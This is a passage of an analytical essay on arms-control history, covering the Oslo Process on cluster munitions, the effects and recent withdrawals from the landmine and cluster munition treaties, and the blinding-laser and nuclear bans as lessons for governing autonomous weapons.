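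After Vienna, only arguments based on a weapon's effects had much chance of winning it an exclusion from the ban. The strongest candidates were shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, whose submunitions each use sensors to target a single vehicle. Norway supported excluding them, which surprised some campaigning governments, while Austria was moving towards a ban with almost no exclusions. Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist, suggested using weight as a criterion. This interested French officials, who wanted to keep BONUS and a missile for destroying runways, and France and Norway began private talks.

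The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* uses weight twice. Its definition excludes submunitions of 20 kilograms or more, such as heavy runway-busting charges. Below that limit, a weapon escapes the ban only if it meets all five of the convention's conditions, one of which is a minimum submunition weight. The Ogre and BONUS show how the test works.

| Condition | F.1 Ogre | BONUS |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | No: 63 | Yes: two |
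| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No: 244 grams | Yes |
| Each detects and engages a single target | No: they saturate an area | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruct mechanism | Has a self-destruct device, but has already failed the test | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivating feature | Cannot change the result | Yes |

When France signed the treaty, it withdrew the Ogre from service and kept BONUS. The M-85 fails the treaty's conditions for much the same reasons as the Ogre. Because a weapon must meet every condition, a manufacturer cannot make a shell full of small bomblets comply by fitting better fuses, the remedy governments had spent years discussing in Geneva.

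A weakness of the exclusion is that there was hardly any battlefield evidence about weapons with sensors, whereas negotiators had rejected the M-85 on such evidence. Borrie notes that American forces had used such weapons in combat only in very small numbers. The treaty accepts them because of their design, and only countries with advanced arms industries or the money to buy from them could benefit from the exclusion. But a limit of nine submunitions caps the harm even if the electronics work less well than promised.

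Governments committed to a ban fifteen months before they agreed on what it covered, which is encouraging for AI. However, the definition they eventually reached consists largely of features an inspector can count, weigh or find by taking a shell apart.

### How Britain changed position

Britain, which had used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, made the most important change of policy in the process. Its government was divided from the start. Just before the 2006 review conference, a newspaper obtained a letter in which Hilary Benn, the international development minister, questioned his colleagues' policy. British diplomats still brokered the weak CCW mandate. When the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted Norway's invitation to Oslo, she wrote that Britain did not want a "parallel track" to the CCW, underlining the words by hand. On the final morning in Oslo,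 Benn was still trying to persuade the foreign and defence ministries to endorse the declaration.

Britain expected to give up what it called "dumb" cluster munitions and keep two others, the M-85 and a helicopter rocket. The Vienna study badly weakened the case for the M-85. British officials defended the rocket by arguing that it flew flat instead of in an arc, but this had no obvious bearing on what its submunitions did to civilians. Ireland, the host, chose Dáithí O'Ceallaigh to preside over the Dublin conference. He was a veteran of the Northern Ireland peace process who had recently been ambassador in London, and he understood what the British would need.

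On 28 May 2008, two days before the Dublin conference was due to end, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced Britain would support a ban on all cluster munitions, including those its forces still had in service. The blog Disarmament Insight had expected negotiations to run long that evening, and the next day it published a post titled "Dublin: Done Deal". In 2010 Parliament wrote the treaty's wording into British law, in a schedule called *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc*.

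As with landmines a decade earlier, Britain joined the process believing it could keep an exception, then gave the exception up. Each public commitment made leaving more embarrassing, while the evidence for the exception got weaker. But by then Britain also had good reason to expect that its other main demand would be met.

### The price: joint operations with the United States

That demand concerned interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight together. The draft treaty, like the landmine treaty, forbade members to help anyone commit a prohibited act. In a paper circulated in late 2007, American embassies warned NATO governments that such a clause would disrupt joint planning, training, supply and combat. They said the United States had tolerated the equivalent clause on landmines because its allies did not consider mines central to their defence.

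Australia and eleven other states made very similar points in Wellington. They argued that an officer on a coalition headquarters staff cannot leave the room whenever someone mentions cluster munitions, and that soldiers who call for air support ask for an effect without choosing the bomb. Either might then face prosecution at home. Norway, itself a NATO member, was unconvinced. Its lawyers pointed out that allies already fought together under different treaties and solved the resulting problems in practice. But Australia had called the issue a "red line", and others felt almost as strongly.

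The answer was a new Article 21, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, called "virtually the last" issue solved in Dublin. It lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is theirs alone. They must also encourage non-members to join the treaty and do their best to discourage them from using cluster munitions.

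Campaigners criticised the article sharply, and with reason. It lets a member's forces help plan an operation in which an ally drops cluster bombs, as long as they do not choose the bombs. The text also does not mention foreign stockpiles on a member's territory, and members have disagreed about those ever since. Still, the article left the duties to destroy stocks, clear land and help victims unchanged, and it removed the main American argument against allies signing. Although negotiators in 1997 had refused to weaken the landmine treaty for the United States, those in 2008 made this narrower concession for its allies, and Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan joined in return.

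Ninety-six governments had signed by April 2009, four months after the treaty opened for signature in Oslo, The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* reported.

### The rival protocol

The Oslo Process had the unintended effect of changing the United States' position in Geneva. The United States had opposed any CCW negotiation on cluster munitions, but reversed its position in 2007 in reaction to Norway's initiative, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW* by the British campaign group Article 36. In November 2007 even Russia and China accepted a mandate to "negotiate a proposal". Some of the like-minded states hoped that these talks would limit the ambitions of the Oslo Process, or give them an alternative if its terms were too strict.

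The 2008 talks produced nothing, but they continued after the treaty was complete. In 2010 a new chairman, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, proposed banning certain cluster munitions made before 1980. The proposal went to the CCW's review conference in November 2011 with strong American support. Global Issues' *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2011) reported that the draft would have permitted the use of weapons produced after 1980, many of which the 2008 treaty banned.

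There was a case for accepting a second treaty that banned the oldest cluster munitions. States outside the existing ban held most of the world's stocks, and the new rule would have covered bombs like those Israel dropped on Lebanon after their warranties had expired. Ireland, one of the seven states that had steered the Oslo Process, told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), that it had seen value in strong binding commitments for countries not yet able to join the ban, as long as these were compatible with it. Opponents mainly worried that a second treaty would make the newer weapons acceptable again and give governments an easier agreement to join.

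On 25 November more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties opposed the draft, the Arms Control Association reported, so it could not be adopted under the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch welcomed the end of four years' effort to weaken the ban in *Cluster Bombs* (2011). India's ambassador expressed disappointment in *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta* (2011). Britain, which had earlier shown some sympathy for a protocol, stayed silent in the official sessions, according to Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*.

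The veto that had led Norway to leave the Geneva talks thus protected its treaty. States that make a strong agreement elsewhere can still return to the consensus forum and block a weaker one. In this case, however, blocking it meant that the largest owners of cluster munitions accepted no new rules at all.

### Was it a repeat or a sequel?

The Oslo Process is the best evidence that the Ottawa method did not succeed only because of lucky circumstances in the 1990s. In some respects its task was harder. States were negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW at the same time, NATO armies valued the weapons more than mines, and cluster munitions were difficult to define. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign's umbrella group, had few of the national branches that the landmine campaign had built up over several years. The process still took only fifteen months from the Oslo conference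 to the text. Canada, which had championed the Ottawa Process, spent these years among the like-minded states asking for exceptions.

The Oslo Process was not an independent test of the method, however, because it drew on governments and people from the landmine negotiations. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Norway had belonged to the core group of 1997. Gro Nystuen, who guided the early drafting, had taken part in the landmine negotiations, as had Steve Goose and Paul Hannon of the coalition's steering committee. The landmine campaign added cluster munitions to its work in December 2006 and hired an organiser with Norwegian money. The first full draft largely followed the landmine treaty, and the rules of procedure for Dublin were very similar to those of 1997. Borrie traces the informal network behind the process to trust built during the Ottawa Process and the years of carrying out its treaty.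 Copying the timetable and the rules would not give another group of governments that trust.

In Just Security (2023), Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who also works for Human Rights Watch, presents the Oslo Process as a model for autonomous weapons. Her reasons are the ones Human Rights Watch had given the year before, and any willing group of states could adopt a shared goal, a deadline, a voting rule and the inclusion of survivors and campaigners. But the goal, the deadline and the survivors' involvement were all in place before the Vienna conference, and several governments were still defending the M-85 submunition. A count of unexploded submunitions in Lebanese fields refuted their case, and that count was possible because a war had already happened and deminers were there to carry it out.

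## What the two treaties achieved without the great powers, and the withdrawals since 2025

The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty or the cluster munitions convention. Governments that opposed the Ottawa Process had warned that a landmine treaty without the main producers and users would change little, but for about twenty years the evidence mostly went against this warning. Members destroyed their stocks, and some countries outside the treaties also stopped making or using the weapons. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, however, five European states have left the landmine treaty, one of them has also left the cluster munitions convention, and the United States has sent both types of weapon to Ukraine.

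### What members gave up

Most of the figures come from the campaigns' two annual reports, the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor. The landmine treaty has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). A year earlier, *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), published by the two campaigns' joint organisation, ICBL-CMC, gave 166; five states have left since then and Lebanon has joined. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 112 members of the cluster munitions convention. The stockpile figures below come from the campaign group Mines Action Canada and from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that quotes the latest Landmine Monitor.

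| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members, late 2026 | 162 | 112, plus 12 states that have signed but not ratified |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines, by 94 countries | 1.49 million munitions and 179 million submunitions, by 42 countries |
| Confirmed use by a member | By Ukraine | None |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other explosive remnants | 1,063 |

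The destruction of stockpiles is the hardest achievement to reverse, because a government that changes its mind has to buy new weapons and wait for them. Members have also cleared much mined land. The number of states with mined areas fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, including Croatia, which declared the work complete in March 2026.

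Some of this clearance relied on money from the United States, which is outside both treaties. Its freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted the removal of cluster munition remnants in Southeast Asia, and later cuts reduced the work in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. Even so, the Mines Advisory Group (MAG, 2026) reported that deminers cleared more land of cluster munitions in 2025 than in any earlier year, though the area cleared of landmines fell.

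Production of anti-personnel mines also fell outside the treaty's membership. More than 50 countries once made them, and 41 had stopped by the time Amnesty International USA responded to a 2020 change in US policy. Amnesty found that only the governments of Syria, Myanmar and North Korea had used the mines in the previous five years. The record on cluster munitions is worse. Human Rights Watch lists evidence of current production in nine countries, none of which belongs to the convention. They include China, India, Russia, South Korea and two NATO members, Poland and Romania.

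### Who is still getting hurt

Casualty totals are a poorer test of the treaties than stockpiles. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured ten per cent more people in 2025 than in 2024. The total was the highest since 2020, at about 19 people a day. Earlier editions of the Landmine Monitor recorded about 25 a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013, so much of the early improvement has been lost.

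These totals include factory-made mines, improvised mines, and shells and bombs that failed to explode. A treaty between governments has the most influence over factory-made mines, but casualties from these have also risen. MAG (2025) reported that casualties from manufactured anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 and reached their highest level since 2011.

About half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries that never joined the treaty. Myanmar had 1,891, in a civil war in which both the army and the militias lay mines. Syria had 1,602, many of them civilians hurt by explosives left from the war when they went home after the Assad government fell. Supporters of the treaty can point out that casualties occur mainly where it does not apply, but the totals are also consistent with the sceptics' view that countries with wars to fight were always the least likely to sign.

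Cluster munition casualties are lower than landmine casualties but have risen faster. Scoop's *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs* (2021) reports that the Monitor recorded 277 in 2018, 317 in 2019 and 360 in 2020. The 2025 total of 1,063 was more than three times the 2024 total and the second-highest on record, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026). Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, cluster munitions were used by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which has joined the treaty banning them. Researchers could not verify allegations that Israel had used them in Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, or that Israel or the United States had used them in Iran, one researcher told The National (2026).

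### American policy on a treaty it never signed

The political scientist Adam Bower made the main scholarly case that the landmine ban shaped the conduct of states outside it, in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He argued that a treaty can change what governments regard as legitimate behaviour even if the strongest states reject it. A treaty turns a moral claim into a legal standard, and members and campaigners can use its regular meetings to judge every state's conduct against that standard. The great powers also can't easily dismiss the landmine ban, because it builds on a rule they already accept, that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers. Governments outside the treaty end up justifying their conduct by its standards, and each concession makes the next harder to refuse. Bower applied this reasoning to the United States in *Entrapping Gulliver* (2020).

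American conduct fitted the argument well for a long time, although declared policy was much less steady. Amnesty's review found that the United States had not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, except for a single mine in 2002, and had not exported them since 1992 or produced them since 1997.

| Announced | President | Where US forces could use anti-personnel mines | Aim of joining the treaty |
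|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Korea only from 2003, if alternatives were ready | Yes, by 2006, on the same condition |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Anywhere, if the mines self-destruct; other types only in Korea, until 2010 | Dropped |
| 2014 | Obama | Korea only, with no new production or purchases | Restored |
| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere, if the mines self-destruct or deactivate | Dropped |
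| 2022 | Biden | Korea only | Restored |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere, pending a new policy | Dropped |

Democratic presidents moved towards the treaty and Republican ones away from it. Some of the detail supports Bower. The Obama administration announced the first part of its policy on 27 June 2014, the last day of the treaty members' review conference in Mozambique. It promised to work "diligently" on solutions that would let the United States join, according to Just Security. A government indifferent to the treaty would have had little reason to make the announcement there. The 2020 policy also kept part of the humanitarian standard. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* explained that the policy removed the geographic limits and let the generals in charge of each region decide, but only for mines with self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

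The dates weaken the argument that the mine treaty changed American behavior. American forces last laid mines in quantity in 1991, and exports stopped in 1992, four years before Lloyd Axworthy launched the Ottawa process. The treaty cannot have caused either decision. It may have helped to make them last, but that is a smaller effect and harder to prove. Obama and Biden both wanted to bring the United States closer to the treaty, but they kept the exception for Korea, the one place where the Pentagon insisted that it needed mines.

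### Had armies simply lost interest?

Korea suggests a simpler explanation, that governments gave up mines where they no longer wanted them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states may comply with a treaty because it requires little that they would not have done anyway. After 1991 American troops mostly fought as attackers or occupiers, and had more to fear from mines than to gain from them. Campaigners themselves argued in the 1990s that mines had little military value. If they were right, armies gave up very little, and their compliance is weak evidence that the law constrained them.

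Finland does not fit this explanation so well. It has a long border with Russia, and its armed forces valued mines. It stayed out of the treaty until 2012, when nearly all its European partners were members, and then joined and destroyed its stock. Its generals still valued mines, but staying out had become politically harder, and a Russian invasion seemed unlikely.

Both explanations can therefore be partly right. Pressure from other governments may overcome a modest military interest in a weapon but not a strong one. Testing this properly would require the weapon's apparent value to rise while the treaty stayed the same, which is close to what happened with the war in Ukraine.

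### Mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine

Russia has laid mines throughout its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's government reported in February 2026 that about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, might be contaminated. Its foreign ministry says the mass use of mines since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", because Ukraine is a member of the Ottawa treaty and Russia is not.

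Ukrainian forces have used mines as well. At UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), the Landmine Monitor's researchers said they had identified at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine in use by the two sides. According to UN News (2025), Russian forces have posted pictures of mines they deliver by drone since late 2023, and some of the recent Ukrainian mines also seem to have come from drones. The military experts of the 1990s had assumed that soldiers or aircraft would lay minefields. A cheap drone can replace mines that the other side has just cleared, which may be part of why commanders have become interested in mines again.

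The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, when the Ukrainians were running short of ordinary artillery shells. The Pentagon promised that no more than 2.35 per cent of the submunitions would fail to explode. This was above its old limit of one per cent, but the promise shows that American officials felt they had to answer the humanitarian objection. Britain and Canada, which the convention obliges to discourage other countries from using cluster munitions, restated their opposition to them.

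In late 2024 the United States decided to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines as well. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians "have a need for things that can help slow down that effort", referring to the Russian advance (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). The decision ended a 32-year American export moratorium (ICBL-CMC 2025) and, as the Stimson Center pointed out, broke the policy Biden had announced in 2022. Ukraine, a member of the Ottawa treaty, had promised not to acquire such mines, so the transfer also led it to violate the treaty.

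Biden's officials treated Ukraine as an exception to a rule they still supported, but a year later the Trump administration got rid of the rule. In a memo of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that the country faced one of the most dangerous security environments in its history and that mines had an important role in it. He called them a "force multiplier", the same phrase the department had used to justify the 2020 policy. According to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald, he asked for a new policy within 90 days, with no geographic limits but with a condition about self-destruction.

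The 90 days ran out in early March 2026. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, still describes the memo as the current rule. FCNL also cites reports that American forces scattered anti-tank mines in Iran that month. The landmine treaty permits anti-tank mines, and the latest Landmine Monitor does not list the United States among the governments that laid anti-personnel mines.

Trade in cluster munitions has revived too. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). North Korean cluster munitions appeared in Ukraine the same year. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, and Human Rights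 Watch says the United States and Türkiye have both disclosed plans to supply Ukraine. Israel's contract is perhaps the clearest setback for the idea that stigma influences non-members. Campaigners could reasonably have counted the end of Israeli production as a success, but production restarted once a large customer appeared.

### Ukraine's claim to have suspended the treaty

Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty in the usual way because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. Instead, it told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the fighting ended.

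Switzerland's government decided on 15 October 2025 to lodge a formal objection to the suspension, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). Canada and the UN have also said that the treaty does not allow suspension. Their legal case is strong because members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and the withdrawal clause keeps a government that is at war bound until the fighting ends. That rule would be pointless if the government could suspend its obligations during the war.

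Ukraine's complaint is about fairness more than law. It is defending itself against an invader that has not renounced antipersonnel mines, while its allies ask it to keep a ban that most of them do not currently need to break. The objections have had no visible effect on the battlefield, and the 2026 Landmine Monitor again found that Ukraine had used the mines.

### Lithuania, then four more

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw from the cluster munitions convention, on the ground that the country needed every available means of defence against Russia. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Twelve days later Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced plans to leave the landmine treaty, and Finland did the same in April. The Baltic states'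 withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025).

All five governments that withdrew cited the danger from Russia. They judged that an invasion would be worse than the harm mines do to civilians, and they neither had nor claimed new evidence that this harm was smaller than people had thought. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged other members to condemn the withdrawals loudly. But the treaty gives every member the right to leave, so governments that regretted the withdrawals could not call them illegal, whereas Switzerland could call Ukraine's suspension illegal.

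Poland and Finland plan to produce anti-personnel mines, not just keep the option open. Poland announced in December 2025 that it planned to make and deploy them and might export them, Common Dreams reported. By November 2026 the two countries were planning to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). They need so many partly because they destroyed their old stockpiles under the treaty, which therefore still constrains them until the new mines are delivered.

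Tollefsen and Evans of the ICRC doubt that the mines will help. The governments did not wait for that dispute to be settled, and a defence ministry facing Russia can hardly be expected to assume they are right. The belief that a weapon works therefore weakens the norm against it, whether or not the belief is correct. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the ban had spread to these countries without being internalised. Their armed forces had obeyed it but still thought they might need mines.

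So far, only states on or near Russia's border have left, and no other member followed in the year and a half after Finland's announcement. Norway also borders Russia and remains in both treaties. Lebanon joined the landmine treaty during a period of repeated conflict with Israel, and Vanuatu joined the cluster munitions convention in September 2025. Counting five departures out of 166 members understates the loss, because a promise not to use mines matters most when it comes from a country that might otherwise lay them, and few members had as much reason to do so as these five.

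The Ottawa treaty's rules probably made the five withdrawing states hurry. A member at war cannot leave, so a government that expects to need mines must withdraw before the fighting begins. Ukraine had missed that chance by 2022, and the five states, fearing they might be next, gave notice while they were still at peace.

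## Blinding lasers and nuclear weapons: two bans made in other ways

Two treaties that states made in other ways can help show which features of the Ottawa and Oslo Processes a ban needs. Those two processes were too alike for a comparison between them to show this. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons by a consensus that included the United States, Russia and China. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a ban on nuclear weapons by majority vote, and every nuclear-armed state stayed away.

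### The case against blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong enough beam can also destroy part of a person's retina, and by the 1980s several countries were studying its use as a weapon. Sweden had proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states objected and most of the others said little because they thought such weapons were science fiction. She was an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, which had no full official record when she wrote.

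The ICRC held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991 to establish the facts. At the first, laser specialists, soldiers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapon in quantity and whether it would blind people. A smaller group then studied the technology and the medicine in detail. In November 1990, doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because governments opposed to a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law with six of the scientists. They disagreed about whether existing rules already prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but most wanted a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol.

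These meetings provided evidence of the injuries lasers would cause, roughly as hospital records had for landmines, although there were hardly any victims to examine. The experts could predict the injury because they knew how a laser damages an eye, but they could not settle whether it justified a ban. Many officials accepted that civilians needed protection but doubted that the law limited what an army could do to enemy soldiers in battle, and a blinding laser neither kills nor strikes at random. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) replied that a soldier blinded in combat would probably be shot next, so the weapon was not a humane alternative to killing.

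The campaign benefited from focusing on blindness, a single injury that anyone can imagine. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on its cover, and medical associations, veterans' groups and organisations of blind people joined its call for a ban. The ICRC also had a recent case. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that in 1991 a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder in the Kuwaiti desert. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser.

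That case casts doubt on the ICRC's later, often repeated claim that blinding lasers were the first weapon since 1868 to be outlawed before being used in battle. Human Rights Watch also quoted a US military intelligence finding that laser eye injuries had very probably occurred in the Iran–Iraq war. But no army was believed to have fielded blinding lasers in significant numbers, so the ban was still preventive in the sense that matters for AI.

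### Why the United States dropped its objection

The 1995 CCW review conference was mainly about landmines, and it took up lasers only because Sweden kept pressing the issue. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the United States opposed one, but under the consensus rule a single country could block it.

Two products then made blinding lasers hard to dismiss as science fiction. That spring the Chinese arms company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle, which the Army said could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thought the discovery of both products helped the campaign, because governments that had been indifferent now realised that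 the weapons would soon exist and would spread.

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had secured the American moratorium on landmine exports, and two congressmen had already asked the Clinton administration to support a ban. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. The Pentagon reviewed its policy. On 31 August the government approved a contract for fifty LCMS prototypes. The next day Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. The review conference opened three weeks later.

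The Pentagon was not giving up much. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. People who worked on the programmes told Human Rights Watch that lasers would add little on a battlefield already full of long-range guided weapons. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had reason to play down the weapon's value, but an American general, Jack Nix, also said that hundreds of millions of dollars had produced only two fielded prototypes, which the Army had since taken apart. The Pentagon also said a ban was a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading, and a blinding laser small enough to fit on a rifle would have threatened American troops as much as anyone else's.

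Russia had spoken in favour of a ban in 1994. China had given no opinion until the conference opened, when its delegate said it was ready to negotiate. China opposed one German proposal as too weak because it would not have covered a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

### What the laser protocol left legal

The chairman set aside only four half-days for lasers. A small group of states settled the most disputed wording on the evening of 3 October and presented it as the only possible version. The drafts that Doswald-Beck reproduces show how much the ban narrowed.

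| Text | What it prohibited |
|---|---|
| Sweden's proposal, August 1994 | Using lasers against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their eyesight |
| ICRC's proposal, August 1994 | Blinding as a method of warfare, and any use of laser weapons against eyesight |
| Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Using lasers against eyesight to cause permanent blindness, and using weapons "primarily designed" to blind |
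| Protocol IV, October 1995 | Using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, permanently |

Delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The French took it to mean that blinding was the weapon's only purpose, while the Americans said it also covered weapons that had other purposes too. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text. Britain and the United States also worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. The protocol therefore requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other lasers, and it exempts blinding that is incidental to a legitimate use, including use against optical equipment.

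That last exemption could have made the ban ineffective. A laser aimed at binoculars does not harm them, but their lenses concentrate the beam on the user's eye, so an army could call its weapon an anti-optical device and blind people with it. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded its new policy to protect all its existing laser programmes. A 1994 Army legal memo had concluded that the LCMS would remain lawful even under a ban on weapons intended solely to blind.

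In October 1995, however, the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from sale. Both decisions went further than the ban's text clearly required. Doswald-Beck concluded that governments were following the ban's purpose rather than exploiting its loopholes, although she wrote only months after its adoption.

The protocol also does not prohibit production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that this would require verification, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The ban took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the ICRC announcement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

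The delegates who agreed on lasers in Vienna failed to agree on landmines at the same time, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The consensus rule alone cannot explain the different outcomes, because both negotiations had the same members and the same rule. Armies already had mines and planned to use them, while hardly anyone depended on blinding lasers, and the protocol let everyone keep the lasers they did depend on. States can therefore ban a weapon in advance, without a coalition or a new forum, if the major powers consent and the ban is too narrow to affect what they value, but the laser case gives no reason to think those powers would consent to a broad ban.

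### A nuclear ban by majority vote

Nuclear weapons were the opposite case, because no government that had them was willing to negotiate a ban. Nearly all states, including five with nuclear weapons, belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges its members to pursue disarmament. Its members, like the CCW's, review progress by consensus.

The campaign for a separate ban borrowed from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. As Human Rights Watch recounts, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 at which survivors and scientists described what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. At the last of these, 127 states signed a pledge to work for the prohibition and elimination of the weapons. After another NPT review failed in 2015, supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote and none has a veto. (Some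 campaigners want to use the Assembly for autonomous weapons too.) In 2016, 123 states backed a resolution to hold negotiations, and the Assembly's mandate of 23 December called for a "legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Draft Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons adopted by 122 Countries* (2017).

Negotiators finished the treaty in two sessions in New York between March and July 2017. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the work. Delegates closed the meetings on the final text to campaigners and the ICRC, so both had less access than in Oslo or Dublin. The treaty forbids members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host other countries' nuclear weapons. It also obliges them to help victims of nuclear use and testing, much as the cluster munitions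 convention does for victims of those weapons.

On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the text by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining, according to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*. Article 36's *States adopt treaty banning nuclear weapons* notes that the Dutch had asked for the vote themselves. Under consensus their objection could have stopped the treaty. The voting rule prevented that, which was never necessary in the Ottawa and Oslo Processes.

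The entry condition, however, proved unnecessary. Any UN member could attend without first endorsing a ban, and the Netherlands, the only NATO country to attend, took part although it opposed the result. The negotiations still went quickly because the other opponents boycotted them. This left mainly supporters at the talks, as the Brussels and Wellington declarations had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

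It also meant that the process could not change opponents' minds in the way the Oslo Process had changed Britain's about cluster munitions. Britain never joined the nuclear negotiations. On the day of the vote, Britain, France and the United States jointly declared that they did not "intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty (reprinted in London CND's *UK refuses to 'sign, ratify or ever become party to' nuclear ban*). The UK government argued that only a consensus-based approach that took account of global security could produce results. Its position was at least consistent with its reliance on nuclear deterrence, the belief that an enemy will not attack a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

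### Has the nuclear ban changed anything?

The treaty has 75 members, and 26 more states have signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, these states make up just over half the world's countries. Membership has grown slowly from the 68 that Human Rights Watch counted in October 2022, and at least 21 of the 122 governments that voted for the text have not signed it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

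Members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The conference made every decision by consensus, which is much easier among governments that have already accepted the same ban. These members can aid victims whether or not the nuclear powers join.

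The evidence of any effect on nuclear policy is much weaker. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference, credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use, testing and the sharing of weapons among allies, and with challenging the assumptions behind deterrence. The 2017 joint declaration might also be slight evidence that the treaty mattered, since the United States, Britain and France thought it worth rejecting in public. But neither document identifies a decision that a nuclear-armed government made differently because of the ban.

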